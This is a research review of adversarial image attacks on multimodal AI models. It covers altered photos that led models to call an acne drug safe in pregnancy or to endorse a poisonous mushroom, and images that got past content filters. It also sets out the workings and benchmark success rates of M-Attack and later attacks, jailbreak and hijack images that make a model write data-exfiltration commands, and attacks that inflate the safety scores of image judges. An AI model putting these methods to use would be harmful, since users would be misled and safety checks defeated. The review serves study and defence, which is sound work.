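In the most worrying example, the team altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, to match a supplement for pregnant women. Five of the six models called the pictured product safe to take during pregnancy in all five runs. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. In a similar demonstration, Grok endorsed a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, after the team altered the photograph to match an edible oyster mushroom.

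### Shopping advice

All the models recommended a Casio watch that sells for $440 over a basic one that sells for $50. When the team altered the picture of the cheaper watch to match a Rolex, every model recommended the cheaper watch. The team also took a screenshot of Amazon search results, replaced one smartwatch with an altered picture of a watch made of candy, and gave the screenshot to ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent. Atlas recommended the candy watch and described it as "more premium" than the others.

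The same method can hurt a competitor. Every model preferred an Apple Watch to a cheaper Samsung watch until the team altered the Apple Watch's picture to match a toy candy watch, using a perturbation budget of only 4/255. The paper's text says "most" models then changed their recommendation, while a caption says all did. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often a dishonest seller would succeed with other products.

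The team also got altered images past content filters that had blocked the originals. They reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and received no response.

### Where the attacks failed

Text in the image was the main obstacle, probably because these models read text well. The attack failed on every model when the team altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, but it worked when they altered the whole screenshot, including the words. One article reported the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki and named him in the text. Five of the six models still said every time that it was about Musk, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had declined to identify anyone in an earlier screenshot. In similar tests, when asked what the article said, the model read the headline, looked up the article and named the right person.

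Attacks on images of medicine packaging needed to change pixels by up to 32/255, an eighth of the brightness range and four times the usual limit. Long answers could also reveal the attack. Grok's answer about an altered picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, warned against taking it during pregnancy and then discussed Roaccutane by name. An attentive user would notice the different drug name, but a one-sentence answer contained no such clue.

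The team chose the source and target images by hand. They call their success rates strict lower bounds, because an attacker can try many images in private and publish only the ones that work. This is true of a patient attacker, but because the researchers picked images they judged suitable, the rates don't show how often an arbitrary pair would work.

### How the benchmarks count a success

Benchmarks of targeted attacks avoid this problem by pairing source and target images at random. The researchers alter each source image to match its target, ask a commercial model to describe the result, and check whether the description fits the target. The usual perturbation budget is 16/255, twice the budget of most ETH attacks.

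In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack, which most later papers use for comparison. They noticed that failed perturbations from earlier methods looked like uniform noise with no recognisable detail. M-Attack therefore crops a random part of the altered image at every step, enlarges it, and moves its embedding towards the target's in several surrogate CLIP models. Matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer, another sign of overfitting.

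The paper's subtitle claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, and the measured rates were 95%, 95% and 94%. To measure success, Li and colleagues had each model describe both the altered image and the target image. A language model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and they counted any score above 0.3 as a success.

For a second measure, people labelled each target image with a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and GPT-4o checked how many the description matched. The table gives the percentage of 100 images that passed each test.

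| Test | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.3 | 95 | 78 | 29 |
| At least one keyword | 82 | 75 | 31 |
| About half the keywords | 54 | 53 | 18 |
| All the keywords | 13 | 11 | 3 |

The attack's success rate on GPT-4o therefore ranges from 13% to 95%, depending on how much of the target has to appear in the answer. For at least 13 of the 100 images, GPT-4o's description counted as a success by similarity but matched none of the keywords. Requiring every keyword is probably too strict, because a description can convey the scene without mentioning each detail. But a similarity threshold of 0.3 is clearly too loose, because it includes answers that most people would not call a match.

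The loosest keyword test, which requires only one matching keyword, can also count failed attacks as successes. In later tests on GPT-6 models, a 2023 attack that almost never works on current models still matched at least one keyword on about 14% of images. None of the tests checks whether the answer still describes the original image, so an answer that mentions both the original and the target can count as a success.

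### Stricter scoring or better models?

Later papers report much lower success rates for M-Attack, and they differ from the original in scoring and in the models tested. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) counted an attack as a success only if the similarity was above 0.5. Jia and colleagues required at least 0.5. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the original cut-off of 0.3 and tested models up to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table combines their M-Attack results with the original ones.

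| Model | Similarity required | M-Attack's success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 95 |
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 93 to 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.5 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.3 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 29 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.3 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 53.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 85 |

The large fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 doesn't show that GPT-5.2 resists the attack better, because the scoring cut-off also changed. Stricter scoring alone could produce a fall of that size, as the keyword results for GPT-4o show.

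Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-6 Astra is fairer, since both results use 0.3. M-Attack's success rate fell from at least 93% to 40%, and the share of images that matched all the keywords fell from between 16% and 25% to 10%. But the judge also changed, from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, which may be stricter. A stricter judge can't be the whole explanation, because the new judge passed 85% of M-Attack's images on Claude Sonnet 5.5, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 95% on Grok 4.7. OpenAI's newest models seem to resist this attack better than their predecessors.

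Anthropic's models, by contrast, became easier to fool. M-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 on 29% of images and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 85%, with the same cut-off. Claude was far harder to fool than GPT-4o in 2025 but far easier to fool than GPT-6 Astra by late 2026. A change of judge is unlikely to have caused this reversal. Changes to the companies' image encoders may explain it, but the companies don't disclose enough to check.

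The ranking also depends on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 was the hardest model to fool with the historical photographs in the ETH study, but in Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, M-Attack succeeded against it about twice as often as against GPT-5.4.

### Stronger attacks on newer models

Zhao and colleagues, who include the main developers of M-Attack, found a weakness in its random crops. Two crops that share most of their pixels can produce gradients that point in almost unrelated directions. The patch grid of a vision transformer is fixed, so even a small shift changes the contents of every patch. Their new attack, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from several crops at each step. If each gradient consists of a shared direction plus noise with variance σ², the variance of the average over K crops is at most

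σ²/K + (K − 1)ρσ²/K

where ρ is the average correlation between the noise in different crops. With four crops and a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 0.325σ², about a third of the noise from a single crop. The attack also aims at a few pictures similar to the target, which gives it a steadier goal than random crops of the target.

FRA-Attack, by Yuan and colleagues, instead filters the gradient. It splits the gradient into wave patterns that range from coarse (d = 0) to fine (d = 1), and multiplies each by (1 − d)ᵖ. With p = 1, a pattern at d = 0.25 keeps 75% of its strength and one at d = 0.75 keeps 25%. The idea is that fine patterns mostly reflect peculiarities of the surrogate. The filter raised the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 39.0% to 44.5%, but lowered it on Gemini 3 Flash from 53.1% to 50.8%.

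In 2025, Jia and colleagues presented FOA, an attack that matches groups of patch embeddings as well as whole images. The extended version of October 2026, IAU-FOA, puts less weight on groups with no good counterpart in the target and varies the brightness and colour balance of the altered image during the attack.

All these methods rely on techniques that researchers developed for attacking classifiers. The table lists the older ingredients and each paper's own results.

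| Attack | Older ingredients | Similarity required | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Sign step, ensemble, input variation | 0.3 | GPT-4o 95, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 |
| M-Attack-V2 | Momentum, ensemble, input variation | 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra 60, Claude Sonnet 5.5 97 |
| FRA-Attack | Sign step, momentum, ensemble | 0.5 | GPT-5.4 44.5, Claude Opus 4.6 76.8 |
| IAU-FOA | Sign step, ensemble, input variation | 0.5 | GPT-5.5 69.6, Claude Opus 4.8 82.2 |

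M-Attack-V2 reached 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol when it used two more surrogates, neither of them a CLIP model. GPT-6's better resistance to M-Attack therefore didn't last long as attacks improved.

The ensemble is the part of these attacks with the clearest effect. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP models with one, M-Attack succeeded on 1% or 2% of images, and their own attack on 6% to 23%. Varying the input also helped. Without the changes in brightness and colour, IAU-FOA's average success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5%.

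The evidence on momentum is mixed. Yuan and colleagues found that MI-FGSM, the 2017 momentum method, raised their attack's average success rate on three commercial models from 38% to 60%. In M-Attack-V2, replacing plain sign steps with MI-FGSM raised success on Claude 3.7 from 46% to 57% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. M-Attack-V2 already averages many gradients at each step, which probably makes momentum less useful. In the classifier benchmarks, momentum likewise added almost nothing once an attack varied its input.

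### How far to trust the figures

When different teams use the same cut-off, their results agree well. For M-Attack-V2 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Yuan and colleagues report 62.9% and Jia and colleagues report 63.0%. On GPT-5.4, they report 37.9% and 38.3%, respectively. Both teams used 1,000 pairs of images.

Results from 100 pairs are less reliable than results from 1,000. IAU-FOA averaged 85.5% on six commercial models with 100 pairs and 75.0% on the same models with 1,000. Two competing attacks also dropped about 10 points each, so the smaller set contained easier pairs. M-Attack's 40% on GPT-6 Astra also comes from 100 pairs, and with 1,000 pairs it was 28%. Even with the same number of pairs and the same budget, M-Attack-V2 fooled GPT-6 Luna on 76% of images in one of the paper's comparisons and 58% in another, so a lead of a few points in such a table is weak evidence that one attack is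 better.

Jia and colleagues also chose some of IAU-FOA's settings by testing them on the same commercial models they later used for the comparison, while most settings for the rival attacks came from the original papers. This could have given IAU-FOA an advantage. But in August 2026 they tested the attacks on five models they hadn't used for tuning, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% and its best rival 45.2%, a wider gap than in the earlier comparison, so the tuning can't account for its lead.

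Benchmarks should also report scores for unaltered images, because without that baseline readers can't tell how much of a success rate comes from the attack. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, four older attacks succeeded on 9% to 16% of images for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, but on at most 2% for every other model. Gemma's descriptions apparently resemble many targets by chance.

The budget affects the success rate as much as the choice of attack does. The table shows M-Attack-V2's success rates, in percent, with a similarity cut-off of 0.3.

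| Budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 57 |
| 8/255 | 44 | 51 | 49 | 69 | 98 |
| 16/255 | 68 | 64 | 58 | 94 | 100 |

Grok stands out in these tests, as it did in the ETH study, where it was among the easiest models to fool. Against the other models, attacks usually work at 16 levels and usually fail at 4.

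Giving a model more time to reason hardly protects it from these attacks. M-Attack fooled GPT-5 on 98% of images at its lowest reasoning setting and 93% at its highest. FRA-Attack did about equally well on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack takes effect when the encoder processes the image, before reasoning starts. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons, but M-Attack-V2 fooled it on 98% of images. In some cases, o3 flagged part of the image as uncertain and examined it more closely, but still described something close to the target.

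## Changing what a model sees and changing what it does

An assistant that mistakes a photograph of the acne drug Roaccutane for a pregnancy supplement, and calls it safe, is still following its training, because that answer would be correct for the supplement. Nearly all the attacks on commercial models described so far cause this kind of mistake. Researchers have also computed images, called jailbreaks, that make a model break its rules, for example by giving criminal advice it would normally refuse. Both kinds of attack rely on input gradients, but jailbreak images have transferred far less often to models that the attacker can't access.

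### A test for telling them apart

Zhang and colleagues, the ETH Zurich team behind the Roaccutane test, stress that the models in their attacks stay honest and within policy about what they wrongly perceive. This suggests testing whether misperception can explain an answer by asking if some ordinary, unaltered picture would have made the same answer acceptable. Misperception can explain "safe to take", since a picture of the supplement would justify that answer, but it can't explain instructions for getting away with murder, which no photograph would justify.

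The test shows only that misperception could explain an answer. An image might also make a model say "this is safe" while it still recognises the drug. Asking more questions about the same image can help distinguish the two explanations, because a changed perception should affect all the answers. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) gives examples in which one altered image changed a model's caption, its label for a marked region and the objects it located, all in ways that agreed with each other.

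Some attacks look like one kind but belong to the other. Suppose a content filter mistakes a violent picture for a harmless street scene and lets it through. The platform now hosts something its rules forbid, but the filter applied those rules correctly to what it perceived, so the fault lies in perception. Zhang and colleagues point out that people are supposed to see that this picture breaks the rules, whereas in the drug example they must notice nothing odd.

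Attacks on a model that grades other models' pictures are harder to classify. Any score would be right for some picture, so the test can't tell whether an image made the grader see things that aren't there or pushed it towards high scores.

The size of the harm an agent causes doesn't show whether an attack changed what the model sees or what it does. An agent that clicks "Delete" because it reads the button as "Save" has misperceived the screen, like the browser agent that recommended a watch made of candy. An agent that looks at a holiday photograph and then emails its user's private messages to a stranger has changed its behaviour, because that is not a reasonable response to any holiday photograph.

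### Images that alter behaviour

Two studies from 2023 showed that such images exist, at least for attackers with full access to a model. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. Their images made every model produce toxic text in every trial. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, made little difference. The attack had to change the image by an average L2 norm of 2.71 for the version of MiniGPT-4 trained on human feedback, and 2.51 for the other version.

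Carlini and colleagues started from random noise, so these images were not adversarial examples in the narrow sense. LLaVA was about three to four and a half times as vulnerable as the other models, judging by the average changes the researchers report (0.86 for LLaVA and 2.51 to 3.91 for the rest), although they write that it was ten times as vulnerable.

They also found that the text attacks of the time rarely worked on a safety-trained language model. This was weak evidence that the model was safe, because the better of two text attacks found a solution in only 11% of test cases known to have one. They concluded that safety training is unlikely to remove the risk if it ignores deliberately optimised inputs.

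In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) started with ordinary pictures and limited how much they changed them. They wanted a single image to control a version of LLaVA no matter what the user asked. The table shows their success rates on requests they had not used to compute the images.

| Goal | Unaltered image (%) | Budget 2/255 (%) | Budget 8/255 (%) | No limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
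| Write one fixed sentence | 0 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Write a command that emails the user's text to the attacker | 0 | 0 | 73 | 100 |
| Comply with harmful requests | 4 | 8 | 92 | 64 |
| Answer as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome | 0 | 0 | 5 | 85 |

The email assistant was hypothetical, and the team checked only whether the model wrote a valid command. Schlarmann and Hein had made a different model output sentences they chose while changing each pixel value by at most one level. Smaller changes may have been enough because their images did not have to work for a thousand different requests.

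An image could in principle combine the two kinds of attack if a model misread it as a written instruction and then obeyed it. An earlier team found that they could not move an image's embedding close enough to that of a written instruction to affect the model much, and Bailey and colleagues confirmed this in informal tests.

Bailey and colleagues' images also failed to transfer to other models. Images computed on LLaVA never produced the chosen sentence on BLIP-2, and images computed on BLIP-2 failed on LLaVA. An image computed on LLaVA and a third model together worked for 99.8% of requests to LLaVA and 80.6% of requests to the third model, but for none to BLIP-2. It lowered BLIP-2's loss for the sentence from about 5 to between 3 and 4, which made the sentence more likely, but not likely enough for BLIP-2 to produce it. The researchers noted that the attacks known to transfer changed the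 data in an image, while theirs hid instructions in it.

### The search for jailbreak images that transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested this on a much larger scale. They used more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. Most came from the Prismatic family, which combines a few image encoders with many language models, so the team could compare models that differed in only one part. They computed jailbreak images using 30 models individually and three groups of eight, then had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and how useful the replies to harmful requests were.

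Every image worked on the models used to compute it, including on new requests. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model. Attacking eight models at once didn't help, although attacking more models at once is one of the most reliable ways to make misperception attacks transfer.

The team then looked for exceptions among near-identical models. The percentages are Claude's ratings, rescaled so that 100% is the most harmful and useful reply.

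| Target model | Result |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights, extra training data | Partial transfer: from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model |
| The attacked model itself after further training | Partial transfer that faded: about 40% after three passes through the data, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Same parts, but with the connecting layer trained first on its own | No transfer |
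| A close relative of eight models attacked together | Nearly full transfer, except to the model whose connecting layer was trained first |

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, and they say a different optimisation method might have changed the result. They also discuss a 2024 paper in which Niu and colleagues reported successful transfer. Niu and colleagues counted any reply, even nonsense, as a success if it didn't open with a standard refusal, and they gave no success rates for models without an attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target model one of that paper's examples without an image, they got almost the same harmful reply.

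Some confirmation came from a different type of model. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, attacked Chameleon, which converts images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and learned from images and text together. This conversion blocks the gradient, so they replaced the conversion with a smooth approximation. Their images got harmful replies from the smaller Chameleon model for over 70% of requests, but never from the larger one. On LLaVA-1.6, the images succeeded for 10% of 80 requests, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one reply.

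The approximation makes the result harder to interpret. One type of image stopped working even on the smaller Chameleon once Rando and colleagues restored the normal conversion, so its failure on other models is weak evidence that such images don't transfer between models. The other type is better evidence, because it still worked on the smaller Chameleon for 47.5% of requests but failed on the other models. The larger Chameleon also refused almost everything, and text attacks succeeded on it for at most 6.3% of requests, compared with 41.3% for the best text attack on LLaVA-1.6.

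### Why jailbreak images transfer so poorly

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. Their images could take about 10 to the power of 1.9 million forms, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 for a typical text attack, so it is easy to find one that exploits a single model's quirks. This can't be the whole explanation, because misperception attacks transfer under a budget of 16/255, which still allows an image of the same size more than 10 to the power of a million forms.

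Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich suggest that misperception attacks target low-level visual representations that different models share, and that jailbreaks depend instead on how later training taught each model to behave.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, make part of this idea precise. Suppose network A computes two internal numbers and uses the first as its score. Network B computes the same two numbers in the opposite order and uses the second. Any change to the input changes both scores equally. But adding 1 to the first internal number raises A's score by 1 and leaves B's score unchanged. If B instead stores a random rotation of A's H internal numbers, the best attack on A typically has an effect on B only

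√(2/(πH))

times as large, or about 1.2% for 4,096 numbers. It is also as likely to lower B's score as to raise it.

Gupta and colleagues argue that, for the language model, an image resembles a change to its internal numbers, because the connecting layer inserts the image as embeddings, whereas text is the model's real input. In their tests, text attacks computed on two Prismatic models succeeded on up to 100% of requests for some of the 14 other models, but on none for others. They also compared how the models represented the same pictures and found that no two models had similar representations just after the connecting layer. When they skipped the encoder and connecting layer and optimised the embeddings directly for the language model, the attacks did transfer. They conclude that the connecting layer stops jailbreak images from transferring.

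Yet misperception attacks pass through the same connecting layers and still work, probably because every connecting layer learns from ordinary pictures. The layers' outputs may differ, but each layer learns to turn the embeddings of a Rolex into input that its own language model recognizes as a Rolex. A perturbation that makes the encoder's output resemble a Rolex can therefore work with all of them. A jailbreak image has no ordinary counterpart, so its effect depends on how the particular layer handles unusual embeddings. This would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found no transfer when only the connecting layer's training differed, but none of these studies tested this explanation directly.

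Encoders seem to share much less than the claim of "shared perception" suggests, though enough for an attack on several of them to work on another. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested untargeted attacks on versions of LLaVA with different encoders. The attacks transferred well within a family of encoders and poorly between families, even though the language model was the same. Developers had trained these encoders to resist attack, which may have limited transfer, but the maps that Zhang and colleagues made for their GDA attack also differed between encoders.

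None of these studies compared the two kinds of image directly by computing both on the same surrogates, with the same budget, and testing them on the same targets. The studies also set very different standards for success. A jailbreak has to produce a useful harmful reply, and Bailey and colleagues required an exact sentence, while a misperception attack often needs only a loosely similar description. The whole-model attack on Bard comes closest to separating an attack's goal from its method, because it worked like the jailbreak attacks but aimed for a false description, and it sometimes transferred.

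### Models that grade images

Developers increasingly use multimodal models to judge how well a generated picture matches its prompt or whether it complies with a safety policy. Someone who can inflate the scores could climb a public leaderboard or get an unsafe picture past a filter. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, published in June 2026 by Wang, Pang and colleagues, tested 11 scoring methods, six for quality and five for safety. Some use the probability that the model answers "yes" to a question, some combine the answers to many small questions, and others have the model give a number.

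The team altered 750 generated pictures and 750 unsafe ones with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how much their strongest attack raised the average score, out of 100, from the least to the most affected scoring method.

| Model used to compute the attack | Judge | Task | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Same model | Quality | 0.7 to 35.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Same model | Safety | 1.0 to 24.7 |
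| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Same model | Quality | 8.7 to 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Same model | Safety | 16.8 to 55.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | Quality | 1.4 to 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Quality | 3.6 to 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | GPT-5 | Quality | 0.02 to 0.7 |

The safety scores LLaVA gave rose only slightly, partly because it was already a poor judge of safety. Under one method, it gave the unaltered unsafe pictures an average safety score of 78 out of 100.

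Wang and colleagues' GPT-5 results don't support their claim that the attack transfers robustly to commercial models. The attack raised none of GPT-5's scores by as much as 0.8 points, the most that random noise raised the larger Qwen model's scores. The attack did transfer clearly to larger versions of the same model and to three specialised judges. Two of these judges are based on LLaVA or Qwen. The third, whose average score rose by 6.9 points, combines CLIP with a different language model, FlanT5. The failure on GPT-5 resembles the jailbreak results, but it doesn't show that the attack works like a jailbreak. The team computed each perturbation on only one model, and misperception attacks computed that way also rarely work on commercial models.

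Other results suggest that the judges mostly misperceived the pictures. The attack makes the judge more likely to answer "yes" to questions about a harmless scene. But when one safety method asked whether a picture contained harmful content, where a "yes" lowers the score, the altered pictures made "yes" less likely, which a general push towards "yes" would not do.

In a separate test on Qwen, the team tried directly to make the model answer "yes" when asked whether the picture was safe. Scores rose under two of the five safety methods and fell under the other three. Aiming for the harmless scene instead raised scores under all five, by 18 to 60 points. The full attack also moves the model's internal activations towards those of high-scoring pictures, which may influence the score more directly, so the attack probably changes both what the model sees and what it does.

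### Why safety training cannot fix misperception

Training can help against jailbreak images because a model can learn to avoid harmful replies. Rando and colleagues tested a defence called Circuit Breakers, which alters a model's internal representations to block harmful output. Although it was trained only on text attacks, it cut the success rate of one type of jailbreak image on Chameleon from 71.3% to zero, and of the other from 70% to 3.8%.

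Safety training of this kind can't correct a misperception. In a model like LLaVA, the answer depends only on the question and the embeddings that the language model receives. If an altered picture of Roaccutane produced exactly the same embeddings as an ordinary picture of the supplement, the model would give the same answer for both. Training it to warn about the altered picture would also make it warn about the real supplement, because the information that separates the two pictures is lost before the language model receives any input.

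Real attacks bring the embeddings close together without making them identical, so a model might learn to use the remaining difference. That would mean training the model to recognise perturbations or making its encoder resist them, which is a different task from teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Two of the specialised judges in Wang and colleagues' study had been trained specifically for image safety, but the altered pictures still raised the average safety score from 26.5 to 60.7 on one and from 34.8 to 61.7 on the other.

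Rules about what a model may answer can still limit the damage. A model that declines to identify people won't name the wrong person in a portrait, though the altered news screenshot in the ETH study bypassed that rule.

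## Whether people can see the perturbations

An altered photograph of a dangerous drug misleads people only if they still see the drug and don't suspect that the photograph was altered. Researchers usually call such perturbations "imperceptible", but most limit how much each pixel changes and never check what people see. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms, which measure how much the pixels change. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

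Gilmer, Adams and colleagues explain in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced the budget for a different reason, so that they could assume an altered image keeps its label.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) uses handwritten digits from MNIST to show why the L-infinity norm is better than the L2 norm for limiting perturbations. One 7 and one 9 are only 3.21 apart in the L2 norm. Changing every pixel by 0.25 leaves a digit readable but has an L2 norm of 7, so an L2 budget that allows this harmless change would also let an attacker turn the 7 into the 9. An L-infinity budget of 0.25 allows the harmless change but prevents the attack, because the two digits differ by 0.996 at one pixel.

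In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues write that adversarial examples are commonly misunderstood to be imperceptible by definition. If they were, no adversarial example could fool a person, because people can perceive any change that alters what they see.

### Equal budgets, unequal changes

Sen and colleagues measured when people start to notice different kinds of change to a photograph. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step, and stopped when they could just see a difference. The table gives some of the results for the 42 people who passed the attention checks.

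| Photograph | Change | Median size when noticed (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Panda | FGSM perturbation | about 4 |
| Panda | All colours in a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | All colours in the whole image | 9.5 |
| Cat | All colours in a square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |
| Cat | All colours in a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
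| Cat | 288 red values at random places | 62 |

The whole-image change made dark values brighter and bright values darker, which lowers the contrast. FGSM also changes practically every value by the same amount, yet people noticed it at less than half the size. The two changes to 288 red values are evidence against using any pixel norm to measure visibility, not just L-infinity. A norm depends only on how many values change and by how much, but people noticed the change sooner around the eyes, where they probably look first. The L3 norm came closest to matching people's judgements, but the L3 size at which they noticed a change still varied a lot from one kind of change to another.

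Large pixel changes can also leave the meaning of an image intact. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best MNIST defence of the time, which resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the changes. Every digit stayed easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to zero.

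Some researchers have replaced pixel norms with measures learned from human judgements. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses one called LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce inside a network. But adversarial perturbations are designed to change a network's activations. Sen and colleagues compared how two barely noticeable changes to a photograph of a macaw affected the last hidden layer of Inception v3. A PGD perturbation moved the activations by 13.6, while scattered red dots moved them by 1.8. Learned measures can also be attacked. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible perturbations can often reverse a measure's judgement about which of two images looks more like a third.

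### What the budgets look like

The largest perturbation budget in the 2026 attacks on commercial models is more than 30 times the budget in the panda example. Two studies give some idea of how visible perturbations between those two sizes are. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw face photographs next to altered copies and tried to pick out the altered ones. Zhao and colleagues, who developed M-Attack-V2, asked people to look for signs of alteration in images.

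| Budget (levels out of 255) | Where researchers used it | How visible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1 | Panda, 2014 | Disappears when someone saves the image normally |
| 4 | Apple Watch picture in the ETH study | Volunteers did no better than chance |
| 8 | Most ETH attacks | People flagged 27.4% of altered images |
| 16 | Momentum paper, 2017; most benchmarks in 2026 | People flagged 42% of altered images |
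| 32 | Medicine packages in the ETH study | Noticeable on a screen, according to Elsayed and colleagues |

Whether people notice a perturbation depends on the attack as well as the budget. When Zhao and colleagues compared several attacks at the same budget, people flagged 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from the others. Zhang and colleagues, the ETH team, say that their changes, at a budget of 8 levels, are barely noticeable in some pictures and more apparent in others.

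Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on how they view the images. Sen and colleagues' participants noticed FGSM perturbations at about 4 levels, probably in part because they could watch the change grow and go back to the original image. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a small change. Attackers commonly treat 8 levels as subtle, but the survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses 8 levels as its example of a highly perturbed image.

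### Do the perturbations influence people?

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations that fool many networks also mislead people. They added a layer to each of ten networks to imitate the blur of human vision away from the centre, then used these networks to compute perturbations of 32 levels. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by noise patterns, and 38 participants chose between two answers such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the team flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it had the same strength but no longer matched the picture. The flipped versions almost never fooled the networks.

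| Pictures | Participants | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the flipped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane with a perturbation of 40 levels towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class more often than chance for all three groups of pictures, which poor image quality alone would not explain.

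All the members of that team also worked on a follow-up, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). It reports that the adversarial pictures had raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the flipped control, but it also raises a doubt about this result. When about 50 people sorted the cats and dogs with no time limit, they still got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so perturbations of 32 levels may simply hide some of the details people need.

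Veerabadran and colleagues then used budgets of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Each of three main experiments had about 390 participants, who saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the one that looked more like a cat or, in other rounds, more like a truck.

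With a perturbation budget of 2 levels, people chose the version the attack predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the team had not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget. Visible distortion can't explain the effect, because someone who always picked the more distorted omelette would pick the same one for both questions.

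The shift shows that people respond very slightly to some of the patterns that networks respond to strongly. Participants had to choose one of the pictures even if neither looked like a cat, so the shift doesn't show that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. In a separate test, people who classified single altered images made few mistakes, even at 16 levels.

The result also does not show that brains and networks work alike. Perturbations from convolutional networks and from vision transformers both influenced people, although the two designs are very different. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to statistical patterns in natural images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features, except that people may be somewhat sensitive to them. The team optimised most of these perturbations on six networks at once and made them withstand rotation, resizing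 and shifting, so a perturbation computed on a single network might not influence people at all.

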